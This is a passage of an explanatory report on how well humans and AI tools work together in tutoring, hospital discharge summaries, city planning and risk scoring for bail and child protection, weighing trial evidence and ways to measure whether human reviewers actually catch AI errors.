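The last row is the most interesting, because pupils answered that question without help. LearnLM's advantage over the human tutors is 5.5 percentage points, but the interval runs from 1.4 points in the human tutors' favour to 12.4 points in LearnLM's. The LearnLM Team estimates a 93.6% probability that LearnLM was better. That is encouraging for a trial of this size, but it is also compatible with no benefit, and the outcome is a single multiple-choice question soon after the session. The team describes the trial as exploratory. Because the team consists of the company that makes the model and the company that runs the platform, an independent repetition would be especially useful.

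Tutors approved 76.4% of the 3,617 drafts with no change or a change of one or two characters, usually to an emoji. In all, they changed 926 drafts. The most common reason, behind 44.3% of the edits, was pace. LearnLM kept asking probing questions after pupils had understood, which frustrated them or made them lose interest. Another 19.5% of the edits adjusted the tone, for example to greet a pupil whom the tutor had helped before.

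The trial's results therefore apply to LearnLM with an experienced tutor checking each message. They can't show how pupils would have done with LearnLM alone, because about a quarter of its drafts did not reach them unchanged. The edits may have made little difference, or many pupils might have stopped answering halfway through without them. A third group that received unedited messages would have settled this, though schools might reasonably have refused to take part.

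The trial didn't measure how much tutoring time the AI saved. When the team asked for the tool's most useful feature, 14 of the 17 tutors chose the ability to support several pupils at once. If a tutor can supervise three conversations in the time she would take to conduct one, she could reach many more children, even if each learns no more than before. But she may then pay less attention to each draft and supervise less well than the tutors in the trial did.

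### What the human adds to tutoring

*StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) compared human tutors with unsupervised AI tutors in preparing people for the GRE, an American admissions test for postgraduate study. The 2,383 participants, mostly aged 18 to 23, each took a practice test, spent an hour with an AI tutor, a human tutor or unrelated videos, and then took a second test. The AI tutors taught by text chat and the humans by video call.

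After adjustment for scores on the first test, people with an AI tutor gained 6.2 percentage points more than those who watched videos, or between one and two extra correct answers out of 27. The AI group gained 0.6 points less than people with a human tutor, with a 90% confidence interval from 2.2 points less to 1.0 more. The researchers had decided to call the two kinds of tutoring equivalent if the whole interval lay within about 4 points of zero, and the combined result met this standard. The mathematics section also met it on its own, but the verbal section did not.

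Northcutt and colleagues work for Handshake AI, and their comparison provides less evidence about human tutors than the number of participants suggests. The equivalence test has fewer than two effective degrees of freedom, which usually happens when a few people account for much of the data. The result may therefore reflect those few tutors more than human tutoring in general.

The researchers also excluded sessions with low effort, very rapid answers or frequent switching to other browser tabs. That makes sense in a study of how well an AI explains things, but an important part of a school tutor's job is to keep a reluctant child working, and the excluded sessions are where this would matter most.

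Gurung, Thomas and colleagues (2026) studied that part of the job in *Improving Hybrid Human-AI Tutoring by Differentiating Human Tutor Roles*. In hybrid tutoring, pupils practise with software while a human tutor watches their progress and steps in. The AI in this study was IXL, a platform that chooses exercises based on a pupil's past answers, so it is much simpler than a chatbot.

In the autumn, 635 pupils at one American middle school practised with IXL alone. In the spring, university students joined them by video twice a week as tutors. Pupils below the median on the previous year's state test got *proactive* tutoring, in which each tutor approached about four pupils and spent roughly seven and a half minutes with each. Pupils at or above the median got *reactive* tutoring, in which each tutor was available to about ten pupils and helped those who asked.

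In the spring, pupils near the dividing line spent 25% more time on their exercises than in the autumn and became proficient in 36% more skills. Their growth on a standardised mathematics test was 61% higher. No pupils continued with the software alone in the spring, so other changes at the school between the two terms could explain part of these gains.

To compare the two kinds of tutoring, Gurung and colleagues looked at pupils just above and just below the median, who should be similar in most other ways, and subtracted any gap that already existed in the autumn. They found no significant difference in growth at that point. This suggests that the stronger pupils near the line did not need a tutor to seek them out, but it doesn't show that the median is the best place to divide pupils. Across all pupils, growth was higher with proactive tutoring, but the evidence was marginal (p = 0.065).

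Some randomised evidence supports using tutors sparingly. Gurung and colleagues cite a year-long trial by Bhatt and colleagues in which pupils alternated daily between a human tutor and software. This raised state test scores by 0.23 standard deviations compared with ordinary schooling. Another trial, with a human tutor every day, found a gain of 0.26. The alternating version cost 30% less than daily tutoring. An online version by Ready and colleagues had a much smaller effect, 0.05, and pupils varied greatly in how much they used the software.

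Together with the edits on Eedi, these results suggest that humans may contribute most by noticing when a pupil is bored, stuck or absent. AI can already explain a quadratic equation about as well as many tutors. A service with few tutors might therefore gain more by sending them to pupils who have stopped working than by having them approve every message. This is still a hypothesis, because none of these studies compared the AI alone, the human alone and the two together with the same pupils, and their learners ranged from ten-year-olds to university students.

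### Lesson plans and marking

Teachers can use the same arrangement when they aren't with pupils, by having an AI draft a lesson plan or comments on an essay for them to approve. This could save teachers time or help pupils learn more, and a trial has to measure the two effects separately.

Suppose a teacher spends five hours marking 30 essays, ten minutes on each. If an AI drafts the comments and she still reads every essay before approving them, she might need six minutes each and save two hours. If she reads only the AI's comments, at one minute each, she saves four and a half hours. The second method would look better in a study that recorded only her time, even though she would no longer know which pupils had misunderstood the question and could not adjust her next lesson. Researchers would have to test the pupils later, without the AI, to find out whether they lose anything.

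In a second part of *StudentBench*, 51 experienced tutors made 2,028 comparisons between pairs of AI-written lesson plans, with both plans in a pair based on the same student's test results. They judged whether a plan covered the right topics, set sensible priorities and divided the time well. These ratings have a similar limit because every plan came from an AI. They can help a school choose between models but don't show whether any model writes better plans than a teacher.

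The plans that experts prefer may also not be the ones that teach students the most. The raters preferred plans from Anthropic's models, but among the top quarter of students on the mathematics test, four of the five largest average gains came with Google's Gemini models. Northcutt and colleagues call that finding exploratory, and the gains reflect an hour of conversation as well as the plan, but it is still a reason to measure directly what students learn.

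Checking the materials takes time too. Students disputed about 11% of the answers to the mathematics problems that one small model, GPT-5.4 mini, wrote for them. Some of those students were surely wrong, but a teacher who wanted to hand out such a worksheet would still have to work through the problems herself, which reduces the time the AI saves her.

### Discharge summaries in London

When a patient leaves hospital, a doctor writes a *discharge summary* to inform the patient's family doctor (GP) about the diagnosis, the treatment and what should happen next. Writing it takes time because the information is scattered across many people's notes. If the summary leaves out a blood test that the GP was supposed to repeat, the test may not be repeated.

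Researchers at Imperial College London built a tool that drafts discharge summaries from the patient's electronic record. *Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries* (2026) describes an early version, which they developed on 43 hospital stays and tested on nine. This version fills in structured templates for two sections, the clinical summary and the plan with its requested actions.

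*Clinician Acceptance of Large Language Model–Generated Discharge Summaries* (Goldsmith, Arribas and colleagues, *JAMA Network Open*, November 2026) reports the larger test, which used 1,294 stays at five London hospitals. For about half the stays, 12 doctors assessed a draft by GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model, and for the rest, the summary a clinician had written at the time, without knowing which was which. According to Imperial College London's *Could AI improve discharge summaries*, the doctors would have signed off 92% of the AI's summaries with no more than minor changes, compared with 70% of the clinicians'.

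*AI discharge summaries outperform doctors in London trial* (Yesil, 2026) reports that doctors gave 26.2% of the AI's summaries a score of 3 or higher for potential harm from missing or incorrect information, compared with 45.1% of the clinicians' summaries. For the section on requested actions and plans, the figures were 26.8% for the AI and 51.5% for the clinicians.

The AI's drafts did better on all these measures, but the sign-off and harm figures also show that approval is little guarantee of safety. If 92% of the AI's summaries were fit to sign with minor changes and 26.2% scored 3 or higher for potential harm, at least 18% of all its summaries must have been in both groups. A minor change, such as adding a missing drug, might remove the danger, but only if the doctor notices the omission.

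The doctors in London assessed old cases, and no patient's care depended on the AI's drafts. The test compared an AI working alone with a clinician working alone. It didn't measure how good summaries are when a busy doctor edits an AI draft, which is how the hospital intends to use the tool.

In a South Korean study reported in JUCM, an urgent care journal, six emergency doctors wrote 300 notes manually and produced another 300 by editing AI drafts. Reviewers rated both sets and the unedited drafts from 1 to 5. For completeness, the manual notes averaged 4.03, the edited drafts 4.23 and the unedited drafts 4.34. On this measure there was augmentation, because the edited drafts scored higher than the manual notes, but no synergy, because they scored lower than the unedited drafts. The doctors may have cut details they considered useless, so a lower completeness score doesn't necessarily mean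 a worse note.

The AI's lead in London may also be partly due to weak summaries by the doctors there. Hospitals whose doctors already write good summaries have less to gain from AI. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, eight clinicians at a Dutch hospital compared 292 pairs of summaries, one by a doctor and one by AI, without knowing which was which. Both reviewers of a pair trusted the doctor's summary in 95.5% of cases and the AI's in 85.3%. The AI's summaries were shorter and about as accurate, but less complete.

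Hospitals have begun using AI drafting tools on a small scale. At Stanford, 11 hospital doctors worked with AI-generated summaries in a ten-week pilot. TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing* reports that the summaries had low potential for harm, and that the researchers linked the tool to modest time savings and less burnout among the doctors. The link to burnout is weak evidence because only 11 doctors took part, and neither burnout nor time saved shows whether patients did better after they went home. EMJ's *Health + AI Tech Show* reported in April 2026 that two London hospital trusts were using NHS England's own drafting tool.

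### What an approval rate can show

The approval rate for a tool's drafts is the easiest thing to measure once the tool is in use, but it is hard to interpret because doctors leave a draft unchanged when it is good or when they haven't read it properly. The table compares two invented hospitals where doctors change a draft only if they find a serious error.

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
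| AI drafts | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Drafts with a serious error | 50 | 200 |
| Errors that doctors catch | 40 | 40 |
| Drafts approved unchanged | 960 | 960 |
| Errors that reach the GP | 10 | 160 |

If *e* is the share of drafts with an error and *c* is the share of those errors that doctors catch, then:

approval rate = 1 − *e* × *c*

Doctors at Hospitals A and B both approve 96% of AI drafts. Hospital A's AI makes errors in 5% of drafts (*e*) and its careful doctors catch 80% of those errors (*c*), while Hospital B's AI makes errors in 20% of drafts and its inattentive doctors catch 20% of them. Counting more approvals would not show *e* and *c* separately.

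A blind check can show what share of the AI's errors doctors catch. Independent reviewers compare a random sample of the original drafts with the patients' records, without knowing which drafts a colleague approved. In 100 drafts, they would find about 5 errors at Hospital A and 20 at Hospital B. According to their edit records, doctors at both hospitals corrected 4 of every 100 drafts, so they caught about 80% of the errors at Hospital A and 20% at Hospital B.

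A sample used to measure errors in AI drafts has to include drafts that people approved unchanged. On Eedi, tutors reviewed their own edits after the trial and found five factual errors and no harmful content. The LearnLM Team reports this as an error rate of 0.1% across all 3,617 drafts. But the review covered only the 926 messages that tutors had changed, so it would have missed any errors in the other 2,691. The true rate may well be low. If outside reviewers had checked a random 300 of the 2,691 unchanged messages and found no errors, the team could have said with 95% confidence that no more than about 1% of the unchanged messages, or 27, contained errors.

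In the London study, by contrast, blinded reviewers measured the quality of the drafts, but nobody was approving them on a ward, so the share of errors that doctors would catch in ordinary work is still unknown.

Edit records are more useful when they include the reason for each change. The Eedi tutors' edits for pace and tone are good evidence that they were reading the messages and thinking about the pupil, but weaker evidence that they checked the mathematics, since a tutor can change a message's tone without working through the sum in it. Changes in the edit rate over time are also useful. If doctors edit 20% of drafts in January and 5% in June, and blind checks find as many errors as before, the doctors have become less careful. If the errors have fallen too, the AI has probably improved.

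The software can also record how long a summary is open before the doctor approves it. A 400-word summary takes about 100 seconds to read at 240 words a minute, so a doctor who approves it after eight seconds has not read it. A longer time doesn't show that she did, because she may leave the summary open for five minutes while she answers the telephone.

Even a careful reader of the draft will miss some errors, particularly omissions. A summary that omits a kidney problem can still be clear and consistent. The doctor will notice the omission only if she remembers the patient or opens the original notes, so a hospital should also record whether she opened them before signing.

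## AI in planning applications and city plans

Planning officers, who decide on behalf of a local authority what people may build, can check some of an AI's work against documents, just as a doctor can check an AI's discharge summary against the patient's record. If the software misreads the date on a drawing, they can find the correct date on the drawing itself. But they can't check a record to find out whether a neighbourhood needs a clinic more than a playground.

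Planners use software to check documents against rules, generate layouts of land and roads, and display options for residents and officials to discuss.

### Checking application documents

British planning authorities must publish the documents in a planning application, but data protection law requires them to protect the personal information in them. Before a letter or drawing goes online, someone has to remove signatures, phone numbers and similar details. *Automating Document Intelligence in Statutory City Planning* (Malmqvist and Barber, 2026) describes an AI that helps with this and other routine checks. Barber works at Arcus Global, whose planning software hosts the tool.

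The tool turns the pages of a PDF into images and sends them to a vision-language model, which can interpret pictures as well as text. It then checks that the answer has the expected format and uses simple rules to filter out likely false alarms. If the answer is invalid, it tries again with more explicit instructions. The planning officer sees the results in her usual software:

- For fields such as title, date and scale, the AI suggests values, which she corrects and saves.
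- For personal information, it lists each detail it has found with a confidence score. She confirms each one before the software removes it from the file.
- On site plans, it draws boxes around features that she has asked it to find, such as a north arrow or a scale bar.

Some checks combine the AI with a fixed rule. For example, a location plan may need a north arrow and an accepted scale, such as 1:1250 or 1:2500. The AI looks for the arrow and reads the scale, an ordinary program applies the rule, and the officer confirms or overrides the result. The authority still decides whether to grant permission to build, which the tool does not assess.

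Malmqvist and Barber call this arrangement "AI-in-the-loop". They use "human-in-the-loop" only for deferral, but as the first section uses the term, the planning officer is already in the loop.

The researchers tested an early version on 440 documents from two authorities. It found 97% of names, 94% of addresses, 99% of email addresses, 98% of phone numbers and 92% of signatures. On a matched subset, an older method found 90% of names and 85% of addresses. The median time per document was 35 seconds with the tool and 65 seconds without it. Users accepted 92% of its suggestions. If a borough received 5,000 applications a year with ten documents in each, saving 30 seconds per document would free about 417 hours a year.

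All these figures come from a controlled setting. Four authorities began a pilot in autumn 2025, but the paper reports no measurements from their daily work. It also doesn't measure whether authorities decide applications faster or better.

The most important gap is that the tests measured how many details the AI found by itself, not how many an officer found with its help. An officer who relies on the AI's list won't notice the details it misses, as with omissions from a discharge summary, so up to 8 signatures in 100 could end up online.

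The AI may also have missed more than the researchers counted. They took the correct answers from documents that planners had already prepared for publication, usually one planner per document. So a phone number that both the planner and the AI overlooked did not count as a miss.

### How small errors add up

Even an accurate tool makes mistakes in many applications, because each application contains many details. Suppose an AI extracts 20 items from each application and gets each item right 98% of the time. If the errors are independent, the probability that all 20 are right is:

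0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.668

About 33% of applications would therefore contain at least one error, or roughly 1,660 a year in a borough with 5,000 applications. If officers catch 80% of the errors, the share falls to 7.7%, or about 385 applications. The AI alone would need to be about 99.95% accurate on each item to get 99% of applications completely right.

Errors are unlikely to be independent, because one blurred scan can spoil five fields. If errors cluster, the average is still 0.4 per application, but fewer applications have errors and each affected application has more of them. Clustered errors may be easier to catch, since an officer can see that a scan is blurred and read it more carefully.

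The number of errors is also a poor measure of their effect. A wrong title is a nuisance, but if the AI reads a 1:2500 plan as 1:1250, every length it measures will be half the real length.

### Extract and Augmented Planning Decisions

The UK government's best-known planning tool, Extract, works on old records instead of new applications. Councils keep decades of planning information in scanned PDFs, paper files and archived maps, according to *Extract* (2026) by the Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government (MHCLG). These records cover conservation areas, orders that protect particular trees, and Article 4 Directions, which remove the usual right to make certain changes to a building without applying for permission.

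i.AI, the government's Incubator for AI, divided the work between language models, which extract details such as dates from the text, and a separate process for the maps. According to MHCLG's *Extract* (2025), the developers tested each model for accuracy and speed on a varied set of old documents, each paired with its modern data equivalent.

The government opened Extract to every council in England in June 2026. Users review and correct all its output before exporting the data. MHCLG's *Extract is here* (2026) reports that around two thirds of cases needed only minor edits. i.AI's *Extract evaluation* sets out to compare the tool's accuracy with human performance and to measure how long users take to digitise documents.

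Accuracy is particularly important here because one error can affect many later decisions. If an officer misreads a date in a single application, the mistake usually affects only that application. If Extract draws the edge of a conservation area ten metres too far south and nobody notices, every later application in that strip may be judged under the wrong rules. Software that checks applications against the digital map would repeat the mistake.

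Published estimates of time saved are hard to reconcile. MHCLG's *Coverage of AI planning tools announcement* (2026) summarises press reports that the AI tool Extract, which 20 planning authorities had tried, should save the average council around 255 hours. It also cites an estimate of 250,000 hours a year in total. At 255 hours each, reaching that total would take about 980 councils, far more than England has. Both estimates are forecasts, and they may cover different periods or kinds of work.

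Another government tool, Augmented Planning Decisions (APD), helps more directly with the decision itself. It checks policies, organises evidence and drafts reports for officers handling householder applications, which cover home extensions and similar work. Digital Watch's *UK expands AI-powered planning tools across England* names Barnet, Camden and Dorset as the test councils. The government's announcement, *AI tool to slash planning decision times* (2026), says trials began in May 2026 under an £8.2 million contract with Google Cloud, Google DeepMind and the British company Faculty. If the trials succeed, up to ten more councils will join later in 2026, and a national rollout will follow from 2027.

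Google DeepMind (2026) says the goal is to help officers cut decision times by 50%. What this target means depends on which time the trials measure. Neighbours in England normally have 21 days to comment on an application, and software can't analyse comments before they arrive. APD could therefore halve an officer's work on a case without halving the applicant's wait.

The planned expansion would be a good opportunity for a randomised trial. The trial could count applicants' successful appeals against refusals, but this would miss mistaken approvals, because neighbours in England have no right to appeal against them. An AI that made officers too willing to approve harmful extensions could therefore look successful because it reduced appeals. Independent planners would also need to review a random sample of approvals.

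### Layouts that maximise a score

An AI can also draw the plan. One method is *reinforcement learning*, which trains software by trial and error to achieve a high score. The software starts with a map of empty plots. At each step it chooses a plot and a use for it, such as housing, a school or a park, and it also places the roads. When the plan is complete, a formula gives it a score, *R*.

The software then compares *R* with its expected score, *b*. It becomes more likely to repeat its choices if *R* − *b* is positive and less likely if it is negative. After many attempts, it produces plans with high scores without anyone specifying where a school should go.

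Zheng, Lin and colleagues used deep reinforcement learning in *Spatial planning of urban communities via deep reinforcement learning* (2023). They represented a community as a network of land parcels and roads, so the software could handle irregular sites as well as grids. Its plans scored higher than those of human experts on services, green space and traffic. Human designers who worked with it also produced more efficient plans in less time.

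The comparison with human experts is narrower than it sounds, because it used the same kinds of measures that the software was trained to maximise. Planners may also care about a view, a street market or a group of neighbours who want to stay together, but they get no credit for these if the measures leave them out.

Even a formula with only two goals requires a judgement about how much each one matters. Suppose *w* is the weight that the designers give to people's access to services:

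score = *w* × access + (1 − *w*) × green space

Plan P scores 0.9 for access and 0.4 for green space, and plan Q scores 0.6 and 0.8. If the weight on access, *w*, is 0.6 and the weight on green space is 0.4, P wins by 0.70 to 0.68. If both weights are 0.5, Q wins by 0.70 to 0.65. If the software showed only the winner, a planner wouldn't know how close the result was or that a small change in *w* would have reversed it.

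The designers also have to decide how to combine the interests of different people. In another invented example, the software has to place a clinic for 100 households that live along one road. Sixty are at the north end, 30 are a ten-minute walk south of them, and 10 are at the south end, a 24-minute walk from the north end.

| Site of the clinic | Average walk | Households within 15 minutes | Longest walk |
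|---|---|---|---|
| North end | 5.4 minutes | 90 | 24 minutes |
| Beside the middle group | 7.4 minutes | 100 | 14 minutes |
| Halfway along the road | 9.0 minutes | 100 | 12 minutes |

Software that minimises the average walk to the clinic would put it at the north end, while minimising the longest walk would put it at the halfway point. If the measure is the number of households within 15 minutes, the middle and halfway sites score equally, although their average walks differ. All these calculations are correct, but whoever picks the formula decides whether ten households should walk 24 minutes so that 60 can have a clinic next to their homes.

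Planners can make that decision visible by asking for several plans, each made with a different score, and showing who gains and loses under each one. Councillors or residents could then discuss which plan to choose. A single "optimal" plan makes this discussion harder because it looks like the answer to a technical problem.

Later work uses language models to represent residents' wishes. In *Large Language Model for Participatory Urban Planning* (2024), Zhou and colleagues had a language model play a planner and many residents with different backgrounds. They discussed a land-use plan, which the planner then revised. Such discussions can bring up needs that a simple formula ignores. But the method measures the satisfaction of simulated residents, and real people with the same age and job may want something else.

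### Hamburg's search for refugee housing

In 2016, Hamburg expected about 79,000 refugees, and its existing accommodation was concentrated in certain neighbourhoods. The city asked residents to find sites for 20,000 people. *FindingPlaces* (Noyman, Holtz and colleagues, 2017) describes how the mayor asked researchers to let residents contribute their local knowledge.

The researchers used CityScope, a platform from the MIT Media Lab that projects a map onto a table. Cameras under the table recognised coloured Lego bricks. When a resident placed a brick on a site, a screen showed the site's size, the planning rules, any restrictions and how many people it might house. Residents discussed the site and could then use another brick to propose accommodation for between 40 and 1,500 people. A display counted down from 20,000 as residents added places.

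Hamburg's CityScope was closer to an interactive map than to modern AI. Image recognition detected the bricks, but a geographic database and fixed rules supplied the information. The system did not simulate how building on a site would affect traffic or schools. HafenCity University Hamburg's *Sought, found. The results of the area search* lists such "what-if" questions among the functions the developers still wanted to expand.

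Nearly 400 people attended 34 workshops. City staff assessed each proposal and published their reasons within two weeks. They also added the results to the model, so later groups could see what had happened to earlier ideas.

| Stage | Sites | Places for refugees |
|---|---|---|
| Residents' proposals | 161 | Almost 24,000 |
| Suitable on first assessment | 44 | About 6,500 |
| Realisable in principle, end of September 2016 | 18 | Not given |
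| Recommended for building, end of September 2016 | 5 | More than 600 |
| Recommended for building, according to the 2017 paper | 6 | About 750 |

The six sites would have provided about 4% of the places the city wanted. More than a third of the rejected sites were unavailable because of other uses, such as businesses or sport, and another third were mostly parks and playgrounds that the city wanted to keep.

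These rejections don't show that residents judged badly, because residents may have known that hardly anyone used a particular park, while the city gave more weight to its legal protection. The rejections also don't show whether CityScope helped to find good sites, because nobody compared the workshops with a search by officials alone.

The project's designers made several important choices before the first workshop. To keep the map readable, they combined 30 criteria into three colours, from red for land with severe restrictions to yellow for land with few. Residents could look up the details on a separate screen. But Noyman and colleagues warn that suggestive colours can steer a discussion, and OECD's *CityScope FindingPlaces* acknowledges that the developers' decisions might bias the outcome. Some participants feared that the city had manipulated the data to control their suggestions.

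The question put to residents was also limited to which city-owned land would be suitable. Some participants wanted to consider private land, empty buildings or extra storeys on existing houses. Others asked why refugees needed separate accommodation instead of homes in ordinary new developments. The table could help people choose a site, but it had no bricks to represent these alternatives.

Attendance also varied by district. Altona had 117 participants and Harburg had 29, yet residents' proposals produced 5 suitable sites in Altona and 13 in Harburg. The university was the only venue, and people who lived far away or had little free time were probably less likely to come.

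Some later accounts make the project sound much more successful. Bitton and Haas (2025), in *How AI Can Help Tackle Collective Decision-Making*, write that 5,000 residents took part, more than ten times the number in the project's own paper. They also link CityScope to the housing of thousands of refugees within 18 months. Hamburg may well have housed thousands, but the recommended sites listed in the 2017 paper had room for only about 750 refugees.

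None of these accounts reports how many of the workshop sites Hamburg eventually built on, or measures how refugees and their neighbours fared there. The tests of document checking and the comparison of AI layouts with human plans did not measure built results or residents' welfare either, so none of these sources provides evidence that the tools have made a place better to live in.

### Summarising public consultations

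Most residents who respond to a plan do so in writing, and a council may have thousands of comments to read. MHCLG's *Using AI to support faster local plan consultation analysis* (2026) reports on pilots with planning authorities for consultations on local plans, which set out where and how an area should develop.

An AI tool can sort public comments on a planning application by theme and summarise each group. Researchers can test it by comparing its sorting with that of planning officers, but a single accuracy figure can hide serious omissions. Suppose 500 comments mention traffic and 10 report that a proposed site floods. If the AI finds 480 of the traffic comments and 2 of the flooding comments, it has found 94.5% of the 510 comments but only 20% of those about flooding.

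The flooding comments may be the most valuable, because a consultation is not a vote. If one resident has photographs of a field under water, planners need to know, even if 500 others wrote about traffic. A good test would therefore report results for each theme and include rare but important facts. It should also have two officers sort the same comments independently, because an AI cannot be expected to match both where they disagree.

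Tools that check application documents may not be able to handle public comments. Malmqvist and Barber leave these for later research because comments vary much more than application forms and drawings. Summarizing comments by category also loses detail. "Residents raised concerns about parking" could describe a driver who wants a second space or a wheelchair user who can't reach her front door.

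### Limits that better computation cannot remove

Planners would still face a difficult decision even if an AI read every comment correctly. Lami and Moroni (2026), in *Urban decision-making is not so much a matter of intelligence*, explain part of the difficulty with the economist Herbert Simon's idea of *bounded rationality*. People can't find the best possible decision partly because their minds have limited computing power and partly because the world is too complex. AI can ease the limit on computing power, but it has little effect on the world's complexity.

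They apply this to *cost-benefit analysis*, which adds up the gains and losses from a project, usually in money. A park has no market price, so analysts may ask residents how much they would pay for it. The answers are unreliable because people may not pay what they say they would, and the wording of the question can influence what they say. People may also value a landmark much more highly when asked about it alone than as part of a larger package.

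Lami and Moroni think AI could help with all of these problems. It could combine more data about how people use existing parks, compare what they say with what they do, and adjust questions that seem to bias the answers. Simulations could also test a policy under many possible futures.

But a city results from many people reacting to one another. A new tram line may raise rents, which may drive out the shops that made the line useful. They argue that the uncertainty is greatest when an authority regulates what others can build, because it may not even be able to list the possible outcomes. Since buildings and roads are hard to undo, they conclude that residents and other affected groups still need to take part directly.

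The argument is theoretical and doesn't establish how much better AI could become at predicting cities. Better forecasts might still prevent some expensive mistakes. Unpredictability is only one reason to involve residents. In the clinic example, everyone knew exactly how far each household would have to walk but could still disagree about where the clinic should go. Lami and Moroni set ethical questions aside, although they note the common criticism that cost-benefit analysis ignores who benefits and who bears the costs.

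### Discretion and accountability in cities

The more officials use their discretion, the more their decisions vary and the harder it is for managers and the public to check them. A planning officer may allow an extension that is slightly too deep because the neighbouring house has no windows on that side. An auditor who sees only the measurements can't tell this sensible exception from favouritism.

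In *AI and the Transformation of Accountability and Discretion in Urban Governance*, Goldsmith and Yang (2026) argue that AI can ease this conflict between discretion and accountability. It can take over routine tasks and give officials more time and better information for complex cases. Generative AI also lets staff without technical training analyse data by asking questions in ordinary language. If the system records their questions, its answers and their changes, managers can see more of how staff reached a decision.

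For the extension, an AI could find 30 earlier cases where the council considered the same rule. The officer could use them to justify an exception, and her manager could check whether she treats similar applicants alike. She would have more freedom to depart from the rule but also be more accountable for doing so, which Goldsmith and Yang call *accountable discretion*.

Their paper is conceptual and uses cases as illustrations, so it shows how this could happen but doesn't measure how often it does. They also recognise the risks of biased data, opaque systems and responsibility spread across too many people. For instance, the 30 earlier cases might reflect years when the council was more generous to applicants who could afford an architect.

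According to Goldsmith and Yang, AI moves discretion between people and levels of an organisation rather than simply increasing or reducing it. Some of it may move to people the public never meets, such as whoever decides which scales the British document-checking tool accepts, or whoever decided which restrictions turned a piece of land red in Hamburg. An officer or resident can question the result in one case, but a change to the rule affects every case. A council therefore needs to publish such rules and name the person responsible for them.

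Records can also give a false impression of accountability. Goldsmith and Yang cite Jorna and Wagenaar's Dutch study of subsidy decisions, which found that the computer system recorded what officials decided but not how much discretion they had used. Similarly, the document-checking tool's log links the AI's suggestions to the items the officer selected and to the final file, which helps to trace a mistaken redaction, but it doesn't show whether she read the document first.

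## Risk scores shown to officials who decide

When a child-protection worker sees that a child scores 17 out of 20, she is looking at a prediction about the next two years. She can't check it against a source document, the way a planning officer can check a date against the drawing it came from. She has to decide today whether to send an investigator, and she may never learn whether the prediction would have come true.

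### From old records to an intervention

To build a risk score, developers take past cases and choose an outcome to predict, such as whether a child entered foster care. They train a model to estimate the probability of that outcome from facts on record at the time. The agency turns the probability into a score and may set a threshold above which a case gets special treatment. An official sees the score and decides what to do. The score affects the person only through what happens next, such as a home visit, a place on a programme or a night in jail.

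Suppose a hotline receives 10,000 referrals, each a report that one child may be in danger, and 500 of the children will come to harm if nobody intervenes. The *base rate* of harm is therefore 5%. A model flags the 1,000 referrals with the highest scores.

| | Will come to harm | Will not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |
| Not flagged | 300 | 8,700 | 9,000 |
| All referrals | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

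A flagged child has a 20% risk of harm, four times the average, so the score is informative. But four out of five flags are false alarms, and most of the children who will come to harm are not flagged. A lower threshold would find more of these children but disturb more families. If the 1,000 referrals with the next-highest scores include another 100 children who will come to harm, flagging all 2,000 would find 300 such children but also flag 1,700 others. As in breast screening, the right threshold depends on how bad a false alarm is compared with a missed case. In this case, it also depends on how many investigators the agency has.

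The score's benefit is smaller than the table suggests, because workers would find some of these children without it. Suppose the agency can investigate 1,000 families, and workers on their own would reach 150 of the 500 children. Following the score exactly would reach 50 more. If an investigation prevents harm in a quarter of such cases, the score would protect 12 or 13 more children out of 10,000. It would protect none if investigators had no help to offer, however accurate it was. Workers might do better than the score alone by combining it with what the caller told them.

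### Outcomes that nobody can observe

Agencies usually test a score on past cases, but a past case shows only what happened after the decision the official made. Researchers call this the problem of *selective labels*. A judge who keeps a man in jail before his trial never finds out whether he would have come to court. The data therefore contain outcomes only for the people judges released, who may have been safer in ways the records don't show. For example, a relative may have come with them and promised to drive them to court. A model trained on these data may underestimate the risk of detained people with similar records.

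In child protection, the records continue after an investigation, but the investigation may have changed the outcome. If a visit kept a child safe, the record shows no later harm, and a model trained on it may rate similar families as not needing a visit. The predicted outcome can also be an official's decision, such as placing a child in foster care. Children rarely enter foster care unless somebody has first investigated the family, so the model partly predicts which families the agency chose to investigate.

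A score can look accurate on past cases without improving any decision. To find out whether it helps, researchers have to compare officials who see it with officials who don't.

### A judge with and without a score

Ben-Michael and Imai (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, developed a way to make that comparison even when some outcomes are hidden. They applied it to their own randomised experiment, in which a judge decided every case but received a score predicting pretrial risks only in cases chosen at random. They count a decision as correct if it imposes *cash bail*, a sum the defendant must pay or pledge to leave jail, only on someone who would otherwise misbehave, for example by missing court.

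In an invented example, each group has 1,000 defendants.

| | Without the score | With the score |
|---|---|---|
| Released without bail | 700 | 680 |
| Of these, misbehave | 140 | 130 |
| Of these, do not misbehave | 560 | 550 |
| Given cash bail | 300 | 320 |

Nobody knows how many of the people given bail would have misbehaved without it. But because chance formed the groups, each should contain about the same number of people who would misbehave if released without bail. With the score, 10 fewer of them are among those released, so 10 more must be among those given bail. The judge imposed bail on 20 more people in total, so the other 10 did not need it. The score prevented 10 mistakes of one kind and caused 10 of the other. In general:

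change in total mistakes = change in released people who misbehave − change in released people who do not

Here that is −10 − (−10) = 0, so the judge has not become more accurate. Counting only misbehaviour would have made the score look like a success. The score may still be worthwhile if a missed court date is worse than unnecessary bail. The calculation assumes that the score affects defendants only through the judge's decision.

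In the real trial, the score did not improve the accuracy of the judge's decisions about cash bail. Replacing the judge with the score alone, or with a large language model, would have made the decisions less accurate. Evaluating an algorithm on its own is harder, because it would release some people whom the judge did not, and nobody knows how they would have behaved. Researchers can therefore only calculate the best and worst results that the data allow. The finding also concerns a single judge, and another might use the same score better or worse.

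*Triage Score* (2026) extends this work with a randomised trial in Utah of the Public Safety Assessment, a risk score used in decisions about release and bail. It compares the judge alone, the judge with the score and the score alone, so it can test for synergy as well as augmentation. It also develops scores that depend on what would happen under each available decision. An ordinary risk score, by contrast, is high for a defendant who will probably miss court, even if bail would not change whether he attends.

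### A randomised trial in child protection

Results in child protection are more encouraging. In a large Colorado county, teams of about five social workers meet on weekday mornings to discuss new referrals, and they send an investigator to about 30% of the families. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025, last revised February 2026) tested whether a risk score helps these teams choose which families to investigate.

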